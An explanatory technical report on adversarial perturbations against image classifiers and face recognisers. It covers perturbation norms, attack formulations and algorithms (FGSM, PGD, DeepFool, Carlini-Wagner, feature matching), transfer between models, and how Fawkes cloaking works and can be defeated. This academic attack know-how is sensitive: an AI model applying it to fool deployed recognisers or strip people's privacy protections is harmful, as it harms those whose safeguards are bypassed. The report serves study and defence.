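# Why adversarial perturbations transfer across inputs and models

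## What an adversarial perturbation is, and the two ways it generalises

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong output, although a person comparing the two inputs sees no difference that ought to matter. Researchers have constructed such changes for speech recognisers, malware detectors and text classifiers, but they have studied image classifiers most closely. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) calls the whole altered input an adversarial example, and the difference between it and the original the perturbation. In this report, x is the original input, δ is the perturbation, and x + δ is the adversarial example.

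The best-known example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave it to GoogLeNet, a neural network trained to sort photographs into the ImageNet categories, and the network correctly returned "panda". They then moved every number in the image up or down by 0.007, in whichever direction increased the network's error, and the network returned "gibbon" with high confidence. On the scale that GoogLeNet uses for its inputs, 0.007 is about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The two photographs look identical, and the published figure amplifies the pattern of changes to make it visible.

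### From pixels to an answer

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers; an ImageNet photograph at a common input size has 150,528. The network transforms this list layer by layer. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, write the whole computation as

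f(x) = w·Φ(x) + b.

Here the feature map Φ is every layer except the last. It turns the image into a vector of activations, called the feature vector. The last layer is a linear readout, which multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant b. With two classes, the sign of f(x) determines the predicted class. With more classes, each class has its own weights and constant, which give it a score, and the network outputs the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores are equal.

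The readout is a weighted sum of the features, so δ can change the answer only by moving the feature vector. The small step from x to x + δ must produce a large enough step from Φ(x) to Φ(x + δ), in a direction that changes the weighted sum.

Training relies on a loss, a single number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient of the loss gives its slope with respect to each weight or pixel. Training uses the slopes for the weights to adjust them so that the loss falls, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the slopes for the pixels to change the image so that the loss rises. Backpropagation computes both sets of slopes, so anyone who can train a network already has the main tool for attacking it.

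### What counts as small

Researchers usually measure δ with one of three norms. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. An attack must keep the chosen norm of δ within a budget, ε.

With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual L∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the CIFAR-10 budget allows a change of at most eight steps in either direction, about 3% of the range. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image change by the full amount, δ has an L2 norm of about 1.7 and an L1 norm of about 96. Changing only one colour value, from zero to full intensity, gives a perturbation of size 1 under all three norms. This is the smaller change by L1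 and L2, but it is almost 32 times the L∞ budget. A claim that a model resists "small" perturbations therefore means little without knowing the norm.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued for L∞ on the grounds that an 8-bit file discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to a change in which every entry is smaller than that. This argument covers only changes below the file's precision. It is an empirical claim that a change of 8/255 leaves a picture's content unchanged, and the human tests described below show that the claim is sometimes false.

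### The discovery of 2013

Researchers studied how to get messages past spam filters before deep learning existed. For deep networks, the subject begins with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which showed that a network can misclassify an image very close to one it classifies correctly, contrary to what had been assumed. For each image, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong class. (This is a targeted attack; an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class.) They found a barely visible change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, classified all of its printed examples as "ostrich". Over 64 images, the average distortion was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

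Random noise reduces accuracy far less than optimised perturbations do. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51%. Optimised changes about one sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero.

Szegedy and colleagues were most surprised that the perturbations also worked on other networks. They split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained two networks of different shapes on one half, and trained a third, with the same shape as the first, on the other half. They then perturbed test digits just enough to fool the first network. The third network misclassified only 5.9% of these digits, against 2.4% under random noise of similar strength. When they enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the third network's error rose to 43% and the second's to 98%, while noise of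 that strength caused errors of less than 3%. The perturbations did transfer, but how often they did so depended heavily on their size. This is expected if a minimal perturbation stops just past the first network's boundary, because it then fails whenever another network's boundary lies slightly further out.

### Training on perturbed inputs

The obvious response is to train on such images, which produces a robust model. Each step of this adversarial training first attacks the current network to find a damaging δ within the budget, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on x + δ under the original label. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to reduce an MNIST network's error on perturbed digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Current practice uses stronger attacks, often of ten gradient steps, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and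 Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation for a training step at nine times that of an ordinary one.

The standard measure of robustness is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so published figures come from a set of strong attacks and are upper bounds, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out. That paper reports an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% robust accuracy. Adversarial training has closed much of that gap. Among the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares at a budget of 8/255, the highest robust accuracy is 75.28%, from a model with 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images.

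Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would correctly classify about 90% of the perturbed images used to test their best network, which scored 73.71%. The estimate is rough because three raters, all from the research team, examined only the 2,629 images that the network got wrong, and the calculation assumes they would have classified the other 7,371 correctly. The perturbations were also designed to fool the network, not the raters. Even so, the team judged that 727 of the images no longer showed the labelled object, because the picture had become unclear or looked like something else. Flawed test images therefore explain part of the models' shortfall from 100%, but they do not explain the gap between models and people. Salvatore and colleagues still describe neural networks as "nowhere near as robust as human vision".

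Robustness also does not bring a model's categories into line with human ones. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four robust ImageNet classifiers to generate 1,008 images, on each of which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier matched the human choices about half the time on the images generated with it. The average across the four had to be about half, because whenever one classifier in a pair agreed with a person, the other did not. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. These models agreed with individual participants on 67.3% of judgements, while participants agreed with one another on 81.3%.

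### Existence, transfer across inputs, transfer across models

The phenomenon raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is why a small δ that changes the model's answer exists for a given input at all. The second, about transfer across inputs, is why a single fixed δ, called a universal perturbation, can change a model's answer on most of the images to which someone adds it. Szegedy and colleagues did not look for universal perturbations in their 2013 experiments; they computed a separate perturbation for each image. The third, about transfer across models, is why a δ computed on one network, the surrogate, also changes the answer of another, the victim. Transfer across models matters in practice because an attacker can train a surrogate privately and use it against a system whose weights are secret.

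Salvatore and colleagues list near-linear behaviour, predictive but fragile features and high-dimensional geometry among the proposed reasons why adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that near-linear behaviour also explains why the examples transfer to models with other architectures and training sets, a further claim that needs separate evidence.

An explanation of why adversarial examples exist may not explain why they transfer. In an early calculation, Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can stretch the distance between two inputs. The limit was 2.75 for the first layer and 10 for the second, and the limits for all eight layers multiply to nearly 800,000. A tiny δ could therefore cause a large change in the scores, though they stressed that a large upper bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist. They also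 said that the calculation did not try to explain why the same examples fool other networks. Both kinds of transfer depend on the direction of the perturbation, and a stretching limit contains no information about direction.

Transfer across inputs can fail even when every input is vulnerable. Suppose all members of a class lie just inside a sphere whose surface is the decision boundary. A small step outward is enough to misclassify any member, but the outward direction depends on where that member lies. A fixed δ that moves one input across the surface moves the input on the opposite side deeper into the class.

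For a linear classifier that works directly on pixels, f(x) = w·x + b, a perturbation can transfer across inputs without necessarily transferring to other models. Adding δ changes the score by w·δ whatever the image is, so a single δ can push every image of a class that lies close enough to the decision boundary across it. If a second linear classifier has weights w′, its score changes by w′·δ, which may be large, zero, or of the opposite sign. Tramèr and colleagues give a thought experiment in which two models learn from separate subsets of the pixels, so a perturbation crafted specifically against one changes no pixel that the other uses.

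Real classifiers usually receive the same pixels, so Tramèr and colleagues also built a case in which both models receive the whole image. They trained a linear classifier and a quadratic one, which can also use products of pairs of pixels, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and adversarial examples transferred between them at a rate above 60%. They then altered two pixels at the centre of every image, giving them values with opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s, so that the product of the two pixels identified the digit perfectly. The linear classifier could not compute the product and kept using the strokes of the digit, while the quadratic classifier came to depend on the product.

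After retraining on the altered images, both classifiers were still vulnerable, but in unrelated directions. The ordinary gradient attack fooled the linear classifier, while changing the signs at the centre pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither perturbation worked on the other model, and an attacker who wanted to fool both had to add the two together. The dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any natural one behaves the same way. But this counterexample refutes the general rule they set out to test, that adversarial examples must transfer between any two models that are accurate on a task and vulnerable to such examples.

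## Finding the smallest change that alters the answer

An attacker wants the perturbation δ to be small but still change the network's answer. These aims conflict because a larger δ leaves more room to change the answer. Attacks resolve this conflict by solving one of three optimisation problems.

The smallest-perturbation problem makes the wrong answer a condition and minimises the size:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to: the network's answer for x + δ is not y.

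Here y is the correct class. The fixed-budget problem limits the size and maximises the loss:

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The weighted problem adds the two aims together:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · G(x + δ).

G is an attack loss, which falls as the attack comes closer to success. The positive weight c sets how much increase in the size of the perturbation is acceptable for a given fall in G. The simplest choice for G is −L. Other attacks use the gap between two class scores, or a distance between feature vectors. In all three problems, x + δ must be a valid image, with every colour value between 0 and 1. A targeted attack replaces "not y" with one chosen class, t.

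### How the three problems relate

Someone who could solve the fixed-budget problem exactly could find the smallest perturbation by solving it at many budgets and taking the smallest ε at which the model's answer changes. *HO-FMN* (2024), a paper on tuning a smallest-perturbation attack, describes finding the smallest perturbation as a search for the smallest ε.

The search for the smallest change only works with a suitable loss. Suppose that a network has three classes and the budget allows two perturbations. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the other classes 0.30 each, so the answer is still right. The second gives the correct class 0.45 and a wrong class 0.55, so the answer is wrong. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. It is 0.92 for the first perturbation and 0.80 for the second, so an attacker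 who maximises it picks the first, which doesn't change the answer. The attacker can avoid this problem by minimising the correct class's score minus the highest other score, because this difference is negative when the answer is wrong and positive when it is right.

A global solution of the weighted problem also solves the other two, for a matching budget or level of loss. If another perturbation were no larger but had a lower attack loss, its weighted sum would be lower too, which is a contradiction. The global solution is therefore optimal for its own budget, and by the same reasoning it is the smallest perturbation that achieves its own level of loss. *Necessary conditions for variational regularization schemes* (Lorenz and Worliczek, 2012) proves a general version for inverse problems, which involve reconstructing a cause, such as a sharp photograph, from imperfect data. The same three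 formulations have long existed in that field under the names of Tikhonov, Ivanov and Morozov.

The converse fails, because a perturbation can be the best choice within a budget without minimising the weighted sum for any weight. Suppose that the attack loss is 10 for the original image, that the lowest loss available at size 1 is 7, and that the lowest at size 2 is 0. With a budget of 1, the best choice is the perturbation of size 1. Its weighted sum is 1 + 7c, against 10c for no change and 2 for the perturbation of size 2. It beats no change only if c is above 1/3, and it beats the larger perturbation only if c is below 1/7, so no weight selects it. This happens because the trade-off curve, which plots the lowest attainable loss against size, lies above the straight line between the neighbouring points at size 1, and minimising a weighted sum never selects a point above that line. Lorenz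 and Worliczek give a smooth example in which the loss has zero slope at the budget-optimal point, so a slight reduction in size lowers the weighted sum whatever the weight. They also note that if size and loss are both convex functions, some weight will generally reach each budget-optimal solution. The loss of a neural network is not guaranteed to be convex, so this result may not hold for it.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) states that some c always makes the weighted problem equivalent to the smallest-perturbation problem. This is not true in general. If the answer in the example changes once the loss falls to 7, the smallest successful perturbation has size 1, and no value of c selects it. But an attacker can clip the loss, counting only the excess over 7. The three losses become 3, 0 and 0, and any c above 1/3 then selects size 1. With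 a clipped loss, the claim holds unless the excess flattens out as δ approaches the boundary. Carlini and Wagner finally adopted a clipped loss.

### The linear case in full

For a linear classifier that works directly on pixels, all three problems have exact solutions. Take an input with three pixels, weights w = (3, −1, 2) and a score of 1.2. A perturbation changes the score by w·δ, so it reaches the decision boundary when w·δ = −1.2. (For now, suppose that every pixel has room to move in either direction.)

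Hölder's inequality states that |w·δ| is at most ‖δ‖ₚ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the smallest δ has size 1.2 divided by ‖w‖_q. When the L2 norm measures the perturbation, the divisor is also the L2 norm, √14. When the L∞ norm does, the divisor is the L1 norm, 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. When the L1 norm does, the divisor is the L∞ norm, which is the largest weight, 3.

| Norm to minimise | Smallest δ | Its L2 size | Its L∞ size | Its L1 size |
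|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (−0.257, 0.086, −0.171) | **0.32** | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| L∞ | (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) | 0.35 | **0.2** | 0.6 |
| L1 | (−0.4, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.4** |

The perturbations differ in shape because the norms measure size differently. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel, so once one pixel has moved by 0.2, the others can move by 0.2 without increasing it. Every pixel therefore moves by the full amount in whichever direction lowers the score. A unit of change in any pixel adds the same amount to the L1 norm, so the smallest perturbation changes only the pixel with the largest weight. The L2 norm depends on the sum of the squared changes. Each further change to a pixel adds more to that sum than the last, so the smallest perturbation changes each pixel in proportion to its weight.

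The limits on colour values can alter these answers. If the first pixel started at 0.1, it could fall by only 0.1, which would lower the score by 0.3. The third pixel would then have to change by 0.45 to lower the score by the remaining 0.9, and the L1 size would rise from 0.4 to 0.55.

In the fixed-budget problem, the perturbation has the same direction but a different length. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, the best perturbation is (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3), which lowers the score to −0.6, well past the boundary.

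The weighted problem shows why attackers must search for c. Suppose the attack loss is the score, clipped at zero, and the size term is the squared L2 norm, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack. With c = 0.1, the best δ lowers the score from 1.2 to only 0.5, so the answer does not change. δ grows in proportion to c until it reaches the boundary at c = 2 × 1.2/14, or about 0.17. Any larger c gives the same δ, because the clipped loss is already zero. An image with a score of 2.4 would need twice the weight, so a c that works for one image can be too small for another. For a real network, nobody can compute the right value beforehand.

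### Algorithms for neural networks

A network's decision boundary is curved, and gradient-based search on a non-convex loss can end at a local optimum that is not the best overall. The following methods approximate the exact solutions in different ways.

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation by minimising the weighted sum c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t), in which c multiplies the perturbation's size. For a fixed c they used box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimiser that chooses each step by estimating the loss's curvature from the last few gradients, and keeps every colour value between 0 and 1. When progress stops, the attacker checks whether the network outputs the target class, adjusts c and runs the optimiser again. A larger c penalises size more, so the attacker wants the largest c that still produces the target class. (Szegedy and colleagues write of the minimum c, which would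 fit if c multiplied the loss instead.) They noted that this procedure is exact for convex losses but only approximate for neural networks. It is also slow, and Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, timed it at more than 50 seconds per image for one CIFAR-10 network on a laptop.

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda photograph, needs one gradient and one step:

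δ = ε · sign(∇L),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at x. This is the L∞ solution from the linear example, with the gradient in place of the weights. It solves the fixed-budget problem exactly if one replaces the loss by its tangent plane at x. For logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability, the method is exact without any replacement. There, a budget of 0.25 raised the error in telling handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

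On a deep network, the gradient's direction may change over the length of the step, and the method cannot adjust for this. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε at which the method would produce a randomly chosen target class. It succeeded in 42% of cases on MNIST and 2% on ImageNet. In the other cases no ε worked, because a larger ε lengthens δ without turning it toward the target class.

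Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the attack starts at a random point within the L∞ budget. It then repeats two operations:

- compute the gradient at the current point and move every colour value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss;
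- if any value is now more than ε from its original, or outside the range from 0 to 1, set it to the nearest permitted value.

This method addresses the fixed-budget problem and is the usual attack in adversarial training. It is not guaranteed to find the largest loss, so Mądry and colleagues tested it experimentally. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of five test images. The final losses for each image fell in a narrow range, although the end points were far apart. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but granted that isolated higher maxima might exist. The experiment cannot rule these out, since all the runs used the same kind of search and could have missed the same places.

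DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, goes after the smallest perturbation without a budget or a weight. With two classes, it replaces the curved score function f by its tangent plane at the current point, and steps to where that plane reaches zero. The step is the L2 solution from the linear example:

−f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖².

If the answer has not changed, the algorithm computes a new tangent plane and steps again. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each other class by dividing the gap between the two classes' scores by the length of that gap's gradient, then steps toward the nearest boundary. At the end it multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02, because the steps can approach the boundary without ever crossing it. For example, if the score is x² − 1 for a single number x, steps starting from 2 lead to 1.25, 1.025 and 1.0003, but never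 get below 1.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call DeepFool greedy and do not claim that it finds the smallest perturbation. On GoogLeNet, its perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.19% of the image's, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. Using the L2 norm favours DeepFool, which minimises it, while the sign method works to an L∞ budget. The difference was much smaller against L-BFGS, which also works with L2. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's figure was 2.3% and L-BFGS's was 2.4%.

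Carlini and Wagner returned to the weighted problem and chose its parts with more care. They minimised

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(highest other score − score of t, −κ).

The second term falls as the score of the target class t rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and it stops falling once t leads by κ. With κ = 0, moving the input past the decision boundary does not reduce this term further.

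They preferred scores to probabilities because the target's score rises almost in a straight line between an image and its adversarial version, while its probability hardly moves at first and then climbs steeply. With a loss based on probability, a weight large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on, and the optimiser reduces the loss without keeping the perturbation small. For one such loss, the best weight averaged about a million. Across the seven losses they compared, the best produced perturbations about a third as large as those from the worst.

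The attack searches over an unrestricted variable and passes each entry through an S-shaped function that only outputs values between 0 and 1, which keeps the colour values valid. For a given c, it runs up to 10,000 steps of Adam, a common form of gradient descent. If the result belongs to class t, the attack tries a smaller c, and otherwise a larger one. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library of attacks, gives pseudocode that stores a new result only if the attack succeeded and the perturbation is shorter than the best so far. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that a c below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while a c above 1 always succeeded but gave longer perturbations. A large c did no harm in the linear example, so the extra length comes from the optimiser rather than the problem. In 70% of cases, the smallest successful c gave a perturbation within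 5% of the best found with any c.

Gradient descent works poorly on the L∞ norm because the norm's gradient involves only the largest entry of δ. Each step shrinks that entry while another grows, and the next does the reverse. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every entry above a threshold and lowered the threshold by a tenth after each success. On ImageNet, this attack could make the classifier output any chosen class by changing only the lowest bit of each colour value.

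An attacker can also search over the budget instead of using c. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor (2021) alternates between pushing δ towards a confident wrong answer within the current budget and adjusting the budget to bring δ closer to the decision boundary. This method directly uses the link between the fixed-budget and smallest-perturbation problems, with gradient steps instead of an exact solver.

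### Every result is only an upper bound

If an attack finds a δ of size 0.3 that changes the answer, the smallest such δ has size 0.3 or less. No attack described above shows how much less. A failed attack does not show that the network is robust either, because the search may have missed a δ that changes the answer.

An attack can overestimate the smallest change that alters the answer, or fail to find a change that exists. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations had an average L2 size of 0.85. Carlini and Wagner's attack, run against every wrong class with the smallest result kept, averaged 0.17, so a robustness estimate based on DeepFool alone would have been five times too high. Earlier attacks mostly failed against defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. It cut their success rate from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner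 found that distillation had made the network's scores roughly a hundred times larger. At that scale, the gradient of the usual loss was so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded it to zero, which left L-BFGS with no usable gradient. Their own attack, which uses the scores directly, succeeded on every image they tried.

Robustness evaluations reduce the uncertainty by running several attacks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that different solvers, and even different settings of one solver, return different distances for the same image. They keep the shortest distance for each image, which tightens the upper bound but doesn't make it exact.

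A model withstands every perturbation within a budget ε on exactly those images whose smallest perturbation is larger than ε. One set of smallest distances therefore gives robust accuracy at every budget, while a fixed-budget attack gives it at only one. Scionis and colleagues found that moving away from the customary L2 budget on CIFAR-10 shifted 17 defences by at least five places in the ranking, so the choice of budget matters when comparing defences.

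### Stopping at the boundary or going past it

The smallest perturbation that changes the answer stops at the decision boundary, so a slight further change to the image may restore the original answer. Wiyatno and colleagues note this about the Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 0. A solution to the fixed-budget problem usually uses the whole budget and ends deep inside the wrong class.

In the linear example, the surrogate has weights (3, −1, 2) and a score of 1.2, as before. The victim has weights (2, −1, 2) and a score of 1.5 on the same input. The smallest L2 perturbation that changes the surrogate's answer lowers the victim's score by 0.94, to 0.56, so the victim's answer stays correct. Doubling the perturbation's length without changing its direction lowers the victim's score to −0.39, and the attack transfers.

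Experiments on networks support this. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models on separate halves of the data and raised κ, which forces the attack further into the target class on the surrogate. The transfer rate rose steadily from κ = 0 to nearly 100% at about κ = 20. Reaching that rate against a distilled network took κ = 40. *TREND* (2020), a study of building ensembles that resist transferred attacks, found that DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 0 transferred less readily than projected gradient descent. Raising κ to 30 improved transfer but also made the perturbations larger, so part of the gain may be due to size alone.

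When an attack uses the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate, it may fail to transfer only because the perturbation is too short, even if its direction suits the victim. Experimenters who want to compare transfer between models therefore give every attack the same budget and let it raise the loss as far as it can. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) uses these maximum-confidence attacks on the grounds that they have a better chance of fooling the victim. The extra length removes much of the ambiguity, but it cannot create a shared direction where none exists. If the victim's weights were (1, 1, −1), the surrogate's smallest L2 perturbation would not change the victim's score, and neither would any multiple of it.

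## Trading feature distance against visual difference

An attacker can aim at a network's features instead of its answer. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took two photographs of different things, a source x and a guide g, and searched for a small change that would give the source the features of the guide:

minimise ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(g)‖₂², subject to: ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

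This is the fixed-budget problem with a feature distance in place of the loss. It contains no class label, so it also applies to systems without a fixed list of classes, such as most face-recognition systems. These compare the feature vector of a new photograph with stored vectors and report a match when two are close enough. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (Massoli, Carrara and colleagues, 2019) found that feature matching fooled such a system more effectively than attacks designed for a classifier.

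### Giving one photograph the features of another

Sabour and colleagues worked mainly with CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and usually let each colour value change by at most 10 of the 255 brightness steps. They divided the feature distance between the altered image and the guide by the original distance between the source and the guide, so a ratio of 1 means no progress and 0 means a perfect match. At FC7, the last layer before the class scores, the average ratio was 0.32 with a limit of 5 steps, 0.12 with 10 and 0.05 with 25. Earlier layers were harder to match, and at the second convolutional layer a limit of 10 steps only brought the ratio down to 0.66.

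The network's predicted class changed along with its features. Over 100 random pairs of photographs, CaffeNet never assigned the altered image to the source's class, and in 95% of cases it assigned it to the guide's. Five other networks, each attacked directly, assigned the altered image to the guide's class in 97% to 100% of cases. A person looking at the altered images sees the source and no trace of the guide.

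An altered image can receive the guide's class even though its features lie in a region that no natural photograph reaches. To check for this, Sabour and colleagues compared each altered image with the natural images whose features lay nearby. In 71% of the CaffeNet pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours. A Gaussian model fitted to the features around the guide also accounted well for the altered image. Images altered by Szegedy and colleagues' method did not match their neighbours in this way. That method aims only for a wrong class, and because a class covers a large region of feature space, it can stop at the region's edge. It also preserved more of the original activity. At FC7, the units active before and after the change overlapped by 39%, compared with 12% for feature matching.

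On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images, but they usually did not assign the guide's class. Some of these misclassifications may be ordinary error, since Sabour and colleagues do not report how often the same networks misclassified the unaltered sources. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) later developed feature matching into an attack meant to make other models predict a chosen class.

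Such matches can exist without training. Sabour and colleagues repeated the attack on CaffeNet with random weights. With orthonormal random weights, the ratio at FC7 under a budget of 10 steps was 0.12, the same as for the trained network, and with ordinary random starting weights it was 0.26. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) also cites an earlier demonstration that adversarial noise can give any two images nearly identical descriptions under SIFT, a hand-designed method for describing local image structure. A many-layered network can therefore have this weakness before it has learned anything, but trained networks may have it for a different reason, because training could remove one cause and introduce another.

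The attack also failed in some cases. On some handwritten digits and low-resolution pictures, it needed a budget so large that traces of the guide became visible. On a version of CaffeNet retrained to recognise photographic styles, the search at FC7 often stopped far from the guide.

### Cloaking a face

Sabour and colleagues used the L∞ norm but acknowledged that there were better measures of visible difference, such as structural similarity. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) presents a privacy tool built on that measure. People run the tool on photographs of themselves before posting them. If a company then trains a recogniser on these altered, or "cloaked", photographs, the recogniser learns the wrong features for that person and should fail on later, unaltered photographs. The perturbation acts through the training data, whereas the attacks described earlier change the input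 to a trained model.

The ideal cloak moves the features as far as possible:

maximise ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖₂, subject to: DSSIM(x, x + δ) ≤ ε.

In practice Fawkes uses a guide, as Sabour and colleagues did. It picks another person whose features are far from the user's and minimises the distance to one of that person's photographs. The guide gives the search a direction and prevents extreme feature vectors, which a company could easily detect. Fawkes replaces the hard limit with a penalty:

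minimise ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(g)‖₂ + λ · max(DSSIM(x, x + δ) − ε, 0).

The penalty is zero within the budget, which Shan and colleagues set at 0.007.

DSSIM, the structural dissimilarity index, comes from a similarity score called SSIM. A small window slides over both images. At each position the score compares the patch a from one image with the patch b from the other:

SSIM(a, b) = [(2μₐμ_b + C₁)(2σₐb + C₂)] / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + C₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + C₂)].

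Here μ is a patch's mean brightness, σ² is its variance, and σₐb is the covariance of the two patches, which is high when light and dark fall in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1. The usual definition of DSSIM is (1 − SSIM)/2, with SSIM averaged over all windows, so a budget of 0.007 requires an average SSIM of at least 0.986.

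DSSIM is closer to human vision than a pixel norm because it responds to changes in local pattern, but it can overstate or understate how visible a change is. Shifting a pattern of one-pixel black and white stripes sideways by one pixel swaps black and white everywhere. The covariance turns negative and DSSIM rises almost to its maximum of 1, although a person sees the same stripes. In contrast, a blemish that reduces SSIM to 0 in 1% of the windows and leaves the others untouched gives an average SSIM of 0.99 and a DSSIM of 0.005, which is within the Fawkes budget even if the blemish is in the middle of a cheek. Broad shadows also raise DSSIM very little. Darkening a patch from a mean of 100 to 90 without changing its detail gives a DSSIM of about 0.003.

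### How well the cloaks work

Fawkes protected the user every time at a budget of 0.007 when the user and the company had the same feature extractor, the trained Φ to which the company adds its own final layer. The protection rate was 68% when the recogniser had to tell apart two people and above 99% when there were more than six, because protection requires the user's unaltered face to fall into another person's region of feature space.

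Ordinary cloaks moved the features only slightly towards the guide when the extractor was different. Shan and colleagues restored the effect by computing the cloaks on adversarially trained extractors. Protection was then at least 95% in all 32 combinations of extractors and face collections. They also tested three commercial services, but on only one person's face, using 50 cloaked photographs of a team member for training and 32 unaltered ones for testing. Ordinary cloaks gave 100% protection against Microsoft's service, 34% against Amazon's and none against Face++, while cloaks from an adversarially trained extractor gave 100% against all three.

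Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Oriole*, disputed that the cloaks are invisible. They collected 54 photographs of more than three million pixels each, over 300 times the size of the images in one standard face collection, and applied Fawkes with its published budget and settings. The change was hard to see on the small images but plain on the large ones, where one boy's face acquired wrinkles, shadows and irregular purple spots. They judged this by eye, without a formal test with viewers, but the DSSIM formula does allow such marks. The budget limits only an average over the whole picture. In a larger picture, a window of fixed size also covers less of the face, so a shadow can spread over many windows while hardly changing the detail inside any of them.

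Chen and colleagues also showed how a company could defeat the cloaks. The company needs some unaltered photographs of the user, which it cloaks using many different guides. It then trains its recogniser on the results under the user's name. When a new photograph arrives, the company cloaks it too, which moves its features into a region the recogniser now labels as the user. In one setup, this raised the recognition rate under Fawkes from 12.0% to 87.5%, compared with 97.6% without cloaking.

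More recent tests show that protection varies with the recogniser. *AuraMask* (2026) compares Fawkes with newer image filters. On one face collection, VGGFace, ArcFace and FaceNet all scored 1.000 on unprotected photographs. The strongest Fawkes setting reduced FaceNet's score to 0.519, but ArcFace's only to 0.864 and VGGFace's to 0.997. Someone who steals the feature vector of a cloaked photograph may also be able to reconstruct the face. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026), faces rebuilt from the features of Fawkes-cloaked photographs often still passed as the original person on a lightweight recogniser.

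Most of the methods that followed Fawkes try to prevent an already trained recogniser from matching a photograph to the person in it. Published protection rates against unseen models exceed 90%, but *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) traced part of that success to how researchers test the methods. It examined thirteen methods from 2021 to 2026. Most of the evaluations shrank the whole photograph, or a box around the face, to the network's input size. A deployed system instead finds the eyes, nose and mouth, rotates and scales the face to fit a template, and crops it.

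When Parlayıcı and colleagues put the same protected files through these steps, a standard transfer attack's protection rate fell from 54.8% to 24.3%. The rate for the team's own stronger attack fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. On three modern recognisers that neither attack had used as a surrogate, the standard attack lost 90% to 98% of its protection and the stronger one lost 20% to 69%.

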